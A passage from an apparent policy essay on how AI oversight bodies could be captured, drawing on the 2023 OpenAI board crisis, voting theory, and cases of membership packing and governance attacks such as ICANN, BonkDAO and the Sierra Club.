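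Investors had no votes either, but they could make it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Some considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the board, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

The employees may have been partly bluffing. Most did not want to work for Microsoft, and a former employee later called the plan a bluff, according to Wccftech. But the directors could test the threat only by risking the company. Sutskever testified that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his decision "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra reported.

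### What employees stood to lose, and what they knew

Many employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of shares from employees and other holders, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. Divided equally among 750 employees, $1 billion would come to about $1.3 million each, although some sellers were not employees and individual holdings varied. The sale resumed as soon as Altman returned, according to The Information.

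An employee who cared only about money had good reason to sign, because staying at OpenAI without Altman would probably have meant losing the sale anyway. One employee admitted that Altman was "not the best CEO" but said that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. The outside directors could not hold a financial interest in OpenAI, which protected their judgement but also meant that they were risking only other people's money.

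Money was probably not the only motive. Employees had watched the board appoint two interim chief executives in three days, and many may have thought it incompetent. Others felt pressure to sign. The letter was not a secret ballot, and once hundreds of colleagues had signed, anyone who expected Altman to return had a reason to avoid being one of the few holdouts. The 93% signature rate may therefore overstate how many employees wanted the directors gone.

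Employees also knew little about the board's reasons. Publicly, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff then received a statement that blamed a "breakdown in communications" and ruled out malfeasance or problems with finances, safety or security, according to a separate Fortune article (2023). They did not see the report Sutskever had prepared for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

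Some senior people knew more, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had given directors critical feedback about Altman when they asked for it. She also signed the letter. An employee could therefore have signed to save the company without having weighed and rejected the case against Altman.

### Capture, correction or a lack of legitimacy?

The events fit the definition of capture fairly closely, because the chief executive and the main investor helped choose the company's next overseers. While negotiating his return, Altman texted Nadella a proposed board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor to handle the investigation. Those three became the board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026), but he described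 Microsoft's input as suggestions. Altman testified that he returned at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people", California Insider reported.

Others think overruling the board was justified because it had acted carelessly. They can cite an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but had rushed, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever later agreed under oath that the process had been rushed, and said he had not checked some of the allegations in his report with the people involved.

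The review is better evidence about the board's procedure than about Altman. Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the deal that brought him back, selected the firm and oversaw its work. Axios' *AI's destiny* notes that OpenAI released only the summary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026), drawing on an investigation by *The New Yorker*, criticises the review for covering only narrow questions and producing no public report. Altman told the magazine he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received the lawyers' oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called this a lie.

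WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about safety. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a board that cannot trust what the chief executive tells it cannot oversee safety properly. Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

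Most of this testimony comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 the jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The trial therefore did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

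The evidence supports both capture and correction. The directors handled Altman's dismissal badly, and employees had good reason to want better directors. But correcting the mistake without capture would have required someone independent of Altman and Microsoft to choose the new directors.

Landemore and Tasioulas offer a different explanation in *We need to democratize AI*. Without taking a side on the dismissal, they argue that one reason Altman's supporters so easily "steamrolled" the board was that it lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders. Four people had made a decision that affected everyone, and had not properly explained it to employees or the public. They would make AI companies answer to citizens' assemblies.

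Giving better reasons would probably have helped the board, since some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter if they had known about the alleged lying. It is less clear that a public mandate would have saved the board, because employees would have had the same shares to sell and the same offer from Microsoft even if the public had elected every director. The new directors had no public mandate either, but they could govern because employees and investors accepted them.

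### How OpenAI's rules have changed

Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024, when three new directors also joined. The company also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline could give future directors better evidence, but it would not protect them if employees again threatened to leave en masse.

The crisis also made investors wary of nonprofit control, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. OpenAI planned to end that control but reversed course in May 2025. That October it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return for his not objecting:

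- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
- Within a year, at least one other director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
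- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, or gives up its sole right to appoint the company's directors.

These conditions make it harder for the nonprofit to give up its powers quietly. But the notice rule does not cover replacing the nonprofit's own directors, so the events of 2023 could happen again without triggering it.

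The two boards also have nearly the same members. In May 2026 the nonprofit had eight directors, and all except the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. If a second director left the company's board to meet the attorney general's condition, six of the eight would still serve on both boards. If the company's board failed to restrain Altman, most of the people who could replace it would be its own members.

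The rule for dismissing the chief executive changed too. Dismissal now requires two thirds of the company's non-employee directors, instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites an analysis by an expert witness for Musk. The higher threshold makes little difference on a board of this size. If Altman was the only employee among the company's seven directors in May 2026, four of the other six could dismiss him. Four is also a simple majority of seven, and four directors dismissed him in 2023.

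The directors' willingness to use the power has probably changed more. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal, and thinks the new directors put more pressure on the company to deliver returns. Any director considering a dismissal would also know that three of the last four who tried it lost their board seats.

### Employees as an electorate

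OpenAI's employees had no votes, but for a few days they acted as the board's electorate. There is a case for giving employees a formal role in choosing overseers, because they can see whether a company rushes its safety tests or withholds results from its board, which outsiders rarely can. But they may own shares that lose value when an overseer delays a product, and the senior employees who know the most often own the most shares. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would therefore exclude many of the best-informed voters.

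High turnout does not prevent capture. More than nine in ten employees signed the letter, but they shared a financial interest that the public did not. As a compromise, employees could give evidence in confidence and petition for a recall, while people with no stake in the company made the decision. Even then, employees who disliked the result could threaten to leave.

OpenAI's board was unusually vulnerable to that threat because it both ran and oversaw the company, and relied on a few hundred people with rare skills. A developer's employees could not bring down a government institute or an outside evaluator by resigning, although the developer could still deny either one access to its models.

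## How few votes are enough to take control?

Members of a large oversight body would have much less at stake than OpenAI's employees had, and most of them would probably not vote. Anyone who wanted to control the body would then only need to outnumber the few members who voted.

### Why members stay away

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic explanation for low turnout in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). For someone who votes only to affect the result, voting is worthwhile if

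pB > C,

where p is the chance that one vote decides the result, B is how much the better result is worth to the voter, and C is the cost of voting, including the time it takes to learn about the candidates.

Suppose 3,000 other members of the example body vote in a contest between two candidates. If each of them is equally likely to choose either one, an extra vote has about a 1.5% chance of deciding the result. If each has a 52% chance of backing the favourite, the chance of an extra vote being decisive falls to about 1 in 760, and at 55% it is about 1 in 240 million. A member who would gain $100 from honest oversight should therefore value a vote in the 52% contest at about 13 cents, which is too little to justify spending much time on it.

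Downs's condition predicts less voting than actually happens, since millions of people vote in national elections that they have almost no chance of deciding. Many of them feel a duty to vote, or care about what the result means for others. People who join an AI oversight body may well think this way, and for someone who counts the benefit to the whole public, B is very large. But a member can feel a duty to vote without knowing which candidate would stand up to a developer. Downs pointed out that voters have little reason to find out, because a well-informed vote is no more likely to be decisive than an uninformed one.

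The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose honest oversight is worth $100 to each of the example body's 50,000 members, or $5 million in total, and lenient oversight is worth $2 million to one developer. Together the members have more at stake, but each benefits from honest oversight whether or not they campaign for it, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. The developer can't rely on anyone else to campaign for lenient oversight, and could sensibly spend up to $2 million on it. If several developers stood to gain, each might hope the others would pay, but five companies can agree much more easily than 50,000 strangers.

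### The size of a winning bloc

Let N be the number of members, t the turnout among ordinary members, and s the share of those voters who back the incumbent overseers. The incumbents receive stN votes and their ordinary opponents cast (1 − s)tN. A bloc that joins the opponents wins a simple majority once it exceeds the difference:

stN − (1 − s)tN = (2s − 1)tN.

In the example body, N is 50,000. If turnout is 6% and 80% of ordinary voters back the incumbents, 2,400 members vote for them and 600 against. A bloc wins once it has more than 1,800 votes, or 3.6% of the membership. If turnout were 60%, it would need more than 18,000. The table gives this threshold under other conditions.

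| Ordinary turnout | 55% back the incumbents | 80% back them | 95% back them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 600 | 900 |
| 6% | 300 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| 60% | 3,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 |

High turnout gives little protection when opinion is closely divided. If overseers block a popular model and their support drops to 55%, a bloc of just over 3,000 voters can remove them even at 60% turnout. A developer who wants to replace the overseers might therefore do best to wait until they have made a correct but unpopular decision.

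The formula assumes that the 600 ordinary opponents vote the same way as the bloc. This is likely in a yes-or-no vote on removal, where they may not know that the bloc exists. In an election they might prefer a third candidate, and the bloc would then have to beat the incumbents' 2,400 votes on its own. A rule like RIPE NCC's, which requires two thirds of the votes cast for a removal, would raise the bloc's target from 1,801 votes to 4,200. Persuading the incumbents' own supporters to switch takes fewer people, because each switch moves a vote from one side to the other. In a simple majority vote, 901 switches would be enough.

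A bloc can also win more seats without adding people. If the example body filled all nine seats on the same day in nine separate contests, the same 1,801 people could vote in each and take the whole board.

The bloc's main risk is that ordinary members will notice it. If news of a takeover raised their turnout from 6% to 10%, and 80% of those voting still supported the incumbents, the bloc would need more than 3,000 votes instead of 1,800. It therefore has reason to hide its size until voting is nearly over.

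### Turnout in real elections

#### ICANN's worldwide election

In October 2000 ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, let internet users around the world elect five of its directors. According to the Carter Center (2000), which observed the election, about 158,000 people registered, 76,000 activated their memberships, and 34,035 voted. Those who voted were about 45% of activated members, 22% of those who had registered, and a tiny fraction of all internet users.

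Many people dropped out for practical reasons. ICANN mailed registrants a code to confirm their identity, and some of the letters arrived late or not at all. NAIS (2001), a study of the election by academics and nonprofit groups, counts 176,837 registrations, more than the Carter Center does. It found that 43% became active memberships, while another 38% were valid but never activated. Some of these people had lost interest, but others didn't know they had to activate their memberships. Overloaded servers also prevented an unknown number of people from registering at all.

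ICANN gave each of five world regions one seat, although the regions had very different numbers of voters. ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) lists 38,246 members in Asia and the Pacific and 315 in Africa. The Asia-Pacific winner received 13,913 votes and the African winner 67, according to ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000). Those 67 votes were 52% of the African total, so about 130 people voted there, and a bloc of 131 could have outvoted all of them.

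NAIS nevertheless considers regional seats a protection against capture, because even a large and well-organised group would struggle to win in all five regions. It is probably right about the board as a whole. But with separate electorates, each seat takes fewer votes to win, and one seat can be valuable if it comes with access to confidential information or a deciding vote. Even a group that won all five seats would have been far from controlling ICANN, whose board had 19 members (Associated Press, 2000).

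A small electorate can also help critics of an organisation. The North American winner, Karl Auerbach, was one of ICANN's fiercest opponents and led with 1,075 votes to the runner-up's 771. European voters chose a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Voters had nominated both men, whereas ICANN's nominating committee had put forward the winners in the other three regions. If an AI oversight body had already come under a developer's influence, a few thousand determined members might be the only people able to free it.

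The Berkman Klein Center's *Public Participation in ICANN* concludes that the election went relatively well in practice but that ICANN's wider attempt to represent internet users failed.

#### Blockchain organisations

Participation can be low even where voters have money at stake. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, using data from September 2025. In 36 of these DAOs, token holders must register before they can vote, and in 32 of those 36 they had registered fewer than half of the eligible tokens. The paper's figures imply that the share was about 31% at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and 20% at Compound, a lending service.

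The people who do vote have very unequal power. Pahari and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as three voters, on average, held a majority of the votes cast on a Compound proposal. Another study they cite found that in most of the DAOs it examined, three wallets held more than half of the voting power used. These figures don't directly measure turnout among people, because one person can own several wallets and one wallet can vote on behalf of many people. An oversight body with one vote per member would prevent this inequality, as long as it could tell its members apart.

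### How a quorum can protect captured overseers

A quorum can protect against small blocs by raising the number of votes they need. Suppose the example body requires a turnout of 20%, or 10,000 members. If 3,000 ordinary members vote, a bloc of 1,801 would bring the total to only 4,801, and the vote would be void. The bloc would need 7,000 votes to reach the quorum. In general, it needs more than (2s − 1)tN votes and at least (q − t)N, where q is the quorum as a share of members.

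Most of the ordinary voters in this example oppose the bloc, yet they help it reach the quorum by voting. If none of the 3,000 voted, the bloc would need 10,000 votes of its own. Members who oppose a takeover would have to guess whether their votes would defeat it or help it pass by completing the quorum.

Captured overseers can also use a quorum to stay in office. Suppose 8,000 members vote for a recall after a scandal, more than four times the number that could have won without a quorum. If 3,000 supporters of the overseers vote against it, total participation is 11,000, which meets the quorum, and the recall succeeds. If those supporters don't vote, participation is only 8,000, which falls short of the quorum, and the overseers remain. A developer that wanted to keep them in office would only have to tell its allies not to vote.

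An organisation can avoid this problem by requiring a minimum number of votes in favour instead of a minimum turnout. If a recall needed a majority and at least 5,000 votes in favour, the 8,000 members could remove the overseers whatever the overseers' supporters did. A hostile bloc would need 4,400 votes of its own, in addition to those of the 600 ordinary opponents. ICANN instead required at least 5,000 people on its voter roll for the election to count. Nobody could invalidate the election by refusing to vote, but the rule did nothing to ensure a high turnout.

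#### Facebook's user votes

A high quorum can leave voters with no power, as Facebook's user votes show. From 2009, the company let users vote on changes to its terms and privacy rules, and promised to obey the result if more than 30% of them took part. The quorum would have worked the same way if users had been choosing overseers.

The counts for 2009 come from the Minnesota Daily and *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (Ortutay, 2009). Facebook published the June 2012 counts, and the December 2012 counts come from *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012).

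| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Turnout | Result | Votes needed to bind Facebook | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 665,654 | 200 million | 0.33% | Nearly 75% for the new rules | About 60 million | Adopted the new rules |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | Over 900 million | 0.04% | 87% for the old rules | Over 270 million | Adopted the new rules |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Over 1 billion | 0.07% | 88% for the old rules | About 300 million | Adopted the new rules |

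In 2009 Facebook's users voted the way the company wanted, so the quorum made no difference. In December 2012 they rejected its plans by 589,141 votes to 79,731, but turnout fell short of the quorum and Facebook went ahead. The plans included changes to users' right to vote, and DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) predicted that this would be the last such vote.

Facebook had a reasonable case for not treating these results as binding. Fewer than one user in a thousand had voted, and those who did may have been unusually angry. Without a quorum, an organised group of 700,000 people could have rewritten the terms for a billion users. But the quorum of 300 million was so high that users had no realistic chance of reaching it.

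Calling a vote was much easier. Under the 2009 terms, a proposed change went to a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on it. A small group could therefore force a ballot, but Facebook could nearly always ignore the outcome. After the first vote, Facebook's general counsel suggested that the company might lower the 30% threshold, but it was unchanged three years later, when meeting it required five times as many voters.

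Whoever runs a vote can also influence whether it reaches the quorum. An organiser of the 2009 protests complained that Facebook had publicised the ballot poorly. Schrage, a Facebook vice president, replied to similar doubts in 2012 by pointing to the emails and news-feed notices the company had sent. Both may have been right, because even a well-advertised vote on a privacy policy is easy to ignore. But captured overseers who ran the vote on their own recall would have a strong reason to publicise it poorly, since they would stay in office if turnout fell short of the quorum.

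### How one buyer emptied BonkDAO's treasury

BonkDAO, the organisation behind the cryptocurrency BONK, had too low a quorum, requiring votes worth only about 1% of all BONK tokens. In July 2026 someone bought that many tokens and voted to take BonkDAO's treasury.

The proposal, titled "Sowellian BonkDAO", appeared on 30 June, and members had six days to object. It promised a new governance system and rewards for those who voted yes, but its text also openly listed a transfer of 4.43 trillion BONK to an outside wallet.

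Rekt's *BonkDAO* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from public blockchain records. On 4 and 5 July, someone used a wallet to buy BONK on two exchanges and borrow more. On 6 July, the last day of voting, the buyer cast about 882.4 billion votes for the proposal, 0.3% more than the quorum of 879.95 billion. Only 0.7 billion votes opposed it. BonkDAO had about 18,000 members, but Halborn (2026), a security company, found that only six wallets outside the attacker's control had voted.

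The software transferred the tokens as soon as voting closed. BonkDAO put the loss at about $20 million, according to The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). Halborn estimates that the votes cost $4.4 million. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* cites the blockchain analysts Chainalysis, who put the cost at $8 million, some of it borrowed. The lower estimate fits the vote count better, because the winning votes were worth about $3.8 million at BONK's price when the treasury was emptied. The buyer's net cost was probably even lower, because the wallet started selling its tokens about an hour after the vote.

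The quorum failed because it was cheap to reach and the buyer knew exactly how many tokens to buy. The buyer also waited until the last day, which left other members almost no time to respond. Halborn criticises the lack of any delay between the vote and the transfer, because a delay would have given BonkDAO a chance to freeze the money.

Votes can be cheaper still in an organisation that people have largely abandoned. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that somebody spent $20,200 on the tokens of Neutron, a blockchain in maintenance mode, which was enough to pass a vote and take control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The operators of Neutron and a connected network shut both down, so the attacker escaped with only $1.8 million. An AI oversight body that the public had forgotten could be just as cheap to take over if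 it still had the legal power to approve models.

### When the prize is a regulator's favour

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* models when a large token holder would profit from buying enough votes to pass a proposal that harms everyone else. The holder weighs the private gain against the cost of buying the tokens and the loss in value of the tokens it already holds. In data on 570 decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) from 2020 to 2024, those with more concentrated voting power grew more slowly. Growth was lowest where the largest holder had an intermediate share, big enough to sway votes cheaply but too small for the holder to bear most of the damage.

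BonkDAO's attacker had little to fear from either cost. Even if the $3.8 million of tokens had become worthless, the treasury would have covered the loss five times over. Members of an oversight body wouldn't own a tradable share of it, so a developer that controlled 1,801 memberships would lose no money on them when oversight got worse. It would pay only for the memberships, though its reputation might suffer if somebody exposed the scheme.

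The possible gain is also much larger than the oversight body's own funds. Suppose lenient overseers let a developer release a model a month early, and the developer earns $90 million from the extra month. Each of the 1,800 votes would then be worth $50,000 to the developer, even if the oversight body had no money.

Lenient oversight is harder to secure through a captured vote than money from a treasury, however. The BONK left within moments of the vote, but a developer would need the overseers it installed to keep favouring it, perhaps for years. They might change their minds once in office, and the developer could hardly sue them for breaking a corrupt promise. Its bloc would also have to win again at the next election, when members would know more about what the overseers had done. Investigators would have a short list of suspects, because any anonymous thief can use stolen money but only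 a few companies or governments would benefit from lenient oversight of a particular model.

They might not realise there was anything to investigate, because lax oversight can go unnoticed for years, whereas everyone could see that BonkDAO's treasury was empty.

Damage from a corrupt decision by an AI oversight body would also be harder to correct. In *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?* (Castro, 2026), the lawyer Patrick Quinn argues that a court could order BonkDAO's attacker to return the tokens even though the vote followed the organisation's rules. He adds that company law would almost certainly invalidate a similar vote by a controlling shareholder, though it may be hard to show that a token buyer owed other holders the same duties. A court could likewise annul a corrupt approval of an AI model, but if the developer had already published the model's weights (the files needed to run it),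 nobody could retrieve every copy.

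## Who gets a vote, and how can a membership be packed?

Who may vote determines how hard it is to assemble 1,800 extra votes. BonkDAO's attacker needed only money, because anyone can buy tokens. A company cannot add 1,800 citizens to the electorate before a national election, although it can try to win over existing ones.

### Possible electorates

The table compares seven groups that could choose the overseers of an AI oversight body.

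| Electorate | What ties voters to the body's purpose | How an outsider gets in |
|---|---|---|
| All citizens | They live with the effects of AI, though so do people abroad | By becoming a citizen, which usually takes years |
| Users of AI products | They rely on the products and notice some faults | By opening an account |
| Affected groups, such as artists or patients | They expect a particular harm or benefit | By founding or joining a group that claims to speak for them |
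| AI researchers | They can judge the evidence, but many work for developers | By publishing research or taking a research job |
| Dues-paying members | They care enough to pay | By paying |
| Developers' employees | They see problems early, but may own shares | Only if the developer hires them |
| Token holders | Their tokens may lose value if the body fails | By buying tokens |

The people who know most about AI are often the easiest for a company to influence. If employees vote, a developer can shape the electorate by choosing whom to hire. It can also fund or hire researchers, though a limit on voters per employer, like the IETF's limit for its nominating committee, would help. Groups affected by AI are more independent, but somebody has to decide which groups count. A patients' association hoping for new medicines and a union of illustrators losing work to image generators would both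 qualify, and would probably want different overseers.

An electorate of users would be enormous, but that would give little protection against packing if fake accounts are cheap. Many online services check new users by texting a code to their phones, and vendors sell ways around this check in bulk. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price per fake account at $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. Suppose a service with a billion users had the 0.07% turnout of Facebook's last vote, and 80% of those voters backed the incumbent overseers. Just over 420,000 fake accounts voting against the incumbents would be enough to defeat them, at a cost of about $109,000 at the American price. The service might detect many of the fake accounts, but it would have little reason to look for them if it belonged to the developer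 under supervision.

Citizens are the hardest electorate to pack, so a company would have to persuade them instead. Think Big, a political committee funded mostly by pro-AI donors, spent over $8 million to keep Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker who had backed AI regulation, out of Congress, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. He lost. But campaigns on this scale attract attention and opposition. A rival group that favours more oversight raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI-funded groups changed tactics after a bipartisan backlash. At $20 each, the $8 million spent against Bores would pay for 400,000 memberships, eight times as many as the example body has.

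### Moskovitz's argument against open electorates

Some members of the effective altruism community proposed that the community decide collectively how to spend its donors' money. *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a post from January 2023, objected that nobody had defined the community, which might mean people who had read certain books, attended certain conferences or worked for certain organisations.

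Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, replied under the post that he had seriously considered the proposal but found this problem "a complete non-starter". Every electorate he could think of, except one based on where people live, seemed highly vulnerable to people joining to swing votes. He argued that membership dues would not deter them enough when votes controlled large sums, and that a test of members' beliefs would require the community to first settle questions its members disagreed about, such as how much animals matter. Justin Rosenstein, who co-founded Asana with Moskovitz and later started One Project, had advised him that only a geographic electorate or the whole world would work well.

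The argument applies fairly well to AI oversight. If the example body admitted only people who wanted strict limits on AI, it would have settled much of the debate before anyone voted. If it admitted everyone, developers could recruit supporters to join. Membership based on residence is harder to pack because moving house is expensive and governments already keep records of who lives where. But a national electorate would leave out most of the people a powerful model could harm, and no authority keeps an electoral roll for the whole world.

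Moskovitz's main example is weaker than his reasoning. He wrote that a hostile takeover of the San Francisco branch of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, "almost happened" in 2015. According to SFist (2015), campaigners for more housing had tried to recruit 200 people at $15 each, but their candidates lost by nearly three to one. 48 Hills reported that the campaigners had 116 recruits at one point, in a group of about 3,000 members.

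Housing campaigners tried again in 2025 in a neighbouring chapter, where the head of California YIMBY Action urged supporters to join and "flip the chapter". All four of their candidates lost, with 455 to 533 votes each against 922 to 1,006 for the winners (Daily Post, 2025). Another 552 recruits voting for the whole slate would have won all four seats. Both attempts suggest that winning can take few votes, but that finding even a few hundred people willing to join and vote is harder than the price of membership implies.

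#### Why nobody takes over the chess federation

Many organisations admit almost anyone without trouble, as a commenter named Jason pointed out in 2025 under Joseph_Chu's *Debate Poll*, which asked whether some leaders in effective altruism should be elected. The US Chess Federation accepts anyone who pays, unless it has banned them for misconduct, and does not worry that draughts players will join and take it over. A church governed by its members faces a greater risk, so it may ask newcomers to attend classes, sign a statement of principles and have an interview.

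Chess federations are probably safe from packing because outsiders have little use for them, not because their entry rules are good. Jason concedes that choosing an electorate is hard for an organisation that spends a lot of donors' money, since people then have other reasons to want a vote. An AI oversight body faces a similar problem, even if it has little money of its own. In the earlier example, getting its approval for a model one month early was worth $90 million to the developer.

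A church's methods would slow packing, but interviews would give the interviewers power over who votes. If the example body's overseers chose the interviewers, those interviewers could reject applicants likely to vote against the overseers, and membership elections would start to work like co-option.

### The price of packing the example body

At 6% turnout, a bloc needs 1,800 memberships. With dues of $20, these would cost $36,000 if the recruits are unpaid. Higher dues would be a poor deterrent, because a developer for whom each vote is worth $50,000 could pay far more than most honest members.

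The example body could add other conditions, with these effects on the price:

| Condition | What the bloc pays for | Cost | Who else loses a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues only | 1,800 memberships | $36,000 | People who cannot afford $20 |
| A joining deadline before the campaign | 3,000 memberships, in case turnout rises to 10% | $60,000 | People who join because of a scandal |
| A one-year waiting period | Two years' dues for 1,800 members | $72,000 | Everyone who joined in the past year |
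| Ten hours of voluntary work a year | 900 memberships, and $200 for each recruit's time | $198,000 | People with little free time |

A deadline for joining forces a bloc to sign up its members before it knows how many people will vote, so a cautious attacker has to buy more memberships than it may need. The deadline works only if it falls before the attacker has decided to act. It would also help captured overseers, because people who joined in response to a scandal that broke after the deadline could not vote against them.

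A waiting period makes packing a membership even harder and gives other members time to notice a surge. A patient developer could avoid a surge by recruiting about 35 people a week for a year. The wait can also exclude many honest people. In July 2016 the executive committee of Britain's Labour Party decided that only people who had been members for at least six months could vote as members in the party's leadership election (Beatson 2016, *Evangelou v McNicol*). The party leader's spokesman said that this disenfranchised nearly 130,000 members, according to Gilg in the *Solicitors Journal*. The waiting period did little to stop determined outsiders, because anyone, member or not, could pay £25 during a three-day period that month to become a "registered supporter" with a vote. Five new members challenged the waiting period and won in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal sided with the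 party.

An activity requirement also reduces the number of honest voters, so an attacker needs fewer recruits. In the table, half of the usual 3,000 voters fail to complete the ten hours, so the bloc needs only 900 people instead of 1,800. Each recruit costs 11 times as much, but the whole attack costs only five and a half times as much. Some Nordic effective altruism groups expect members to travel to an annual meeting to vote, which is hard to fake but favours people who live nearby. Online activity is easier to fake. Some people had suggested allocating votes by points earned on the effective altruism community's forum, and one participant in the debate over the community's funds guessed that a person could deliberately earn 40 to 60 points an hour there.

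Greenpeace in the United States had a much stricter rule in 2004. Only 66 people could elect its board, and each had to have been involved as a volunteer or staff member for at least six years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hostile Takeover or Rescue?* (2004). Its other 200,000 supporters had no vote. Outsiders could hardly pack such an electorate, but a company would need to win over only 34 people for a majority.

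### The Sierra Club's 2004 election

The best-documented attempt to pack a large membership organisation took place at the national Sierra Club. The club had about 750,000 members and a board of 15, with five seats up for election in 2004. Supporters of stricter limits on immigration already held five seats, according to Voice of America, so they needed three more for a majority. They argued that population growth harmed the environment, but the club was officially neutral on immigration.

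Anyone who paid the Sierra Club $25 by 31 January could vote. An anti-immigration network used its website to urge supporters to join, and the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, warned that white supremacists were doing the same. The club's president, Larry Fahn, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that 30,000 people had joined between late November and the deadline, up from 22,000 a year earlier. He attributed about 8,000 of the memberships to outside campaigns, but this was a guess. He told The Nation's *Sierra Club Votes for its Future* that the club could not explain the rise because it had also been advertising by mail, and a spokesman for the network denied any noticeable increase.

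Only 8.7% of members had voted the year before, casting about 68,500 ballots. At that turnout, 8,000 recruits could have decided a two-way contest if the other voters had split more evenly than about 56% to 44%.

In the Sierra Club's 2004 board election, 171,616 members voted, nearly 23% of the membership and more than double the previous record, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Sierra Club Voters Defeat Challengers' Board Bids* (2004). The five winners each received more than 100,000 votes, while the leading challenger got just under 16,000, Grist's *Sierra Club Members Reject Immigration-Focused Candidates* reported.

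#### What defeated the attempt

The club's defenders had months of warning, because the Southern Poverty Law Center wrote to club officials in October 2003 and voting did not open until the following March. Longtime members formed a campaign group, and the club sent all members an emergency notice naming outside organisations it suspected of interfering. Morris Dees, a co-founder of the Southern Poverty Law Center, stood for the board and asked people not to vote for him, because his candidate's statement would carry the warning to every member. *Anti-Immigration Candidates Rejected in Sierra Club Election* (2004) credits the press campaign and the club's leaders with the record turnout. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which published it, was one of the main participants, but the size of the increase in turnout supports its account.

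The information in the warnings probably mattered as much as the turnout. The leading challenger received fewer than 16,000 votes and might have lost even in a year with lower turnout. But supporters of immigration limits had won seats in earlier elections, and David Karpf, one of the 2004 winners, complained that some candidates had played down their views on the subject. The warnings made this much harder to do.

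An AI oversight body might not be able to copy this defence. The Sierra Club's challengers recruited in public, but a developer could recruit members quietly. The club's leaders also controlled how the club contacted its members and could use that control against the challengers, who accused the leaders of rigging the election. Captured overseers could send the same kind of emergency notice about honest members trying to remove them.

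Member turnout later fell. More than 15% of members voted in 2005, when they rejected a proposal to support immigration limits by more than five to one, according to Grist. By 2026 turnout was 7.53%, and the leading candidate received 31,588 votes, according to the Sierra Club's *Board of Directors Election 2026* (2026). At the 2004 membership price of $25, a bloc large enough to win all five seats would have cost about $790,000, provided that nobody else noticed and turned out to stop it.

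### How late members swung a technical vote in Sweden

A case from the Swedish Standards Institute is closer to AI oversight because a company had a large commercial interest in a technical decision. In August 2007 a working group there was due to decide whether Sweden should support Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, as an international standard. Observers expected a majority to oppose it. More than 20 companies, many with strong links to Microsoft, joined in the days before the meeting or as it began, according to The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007).

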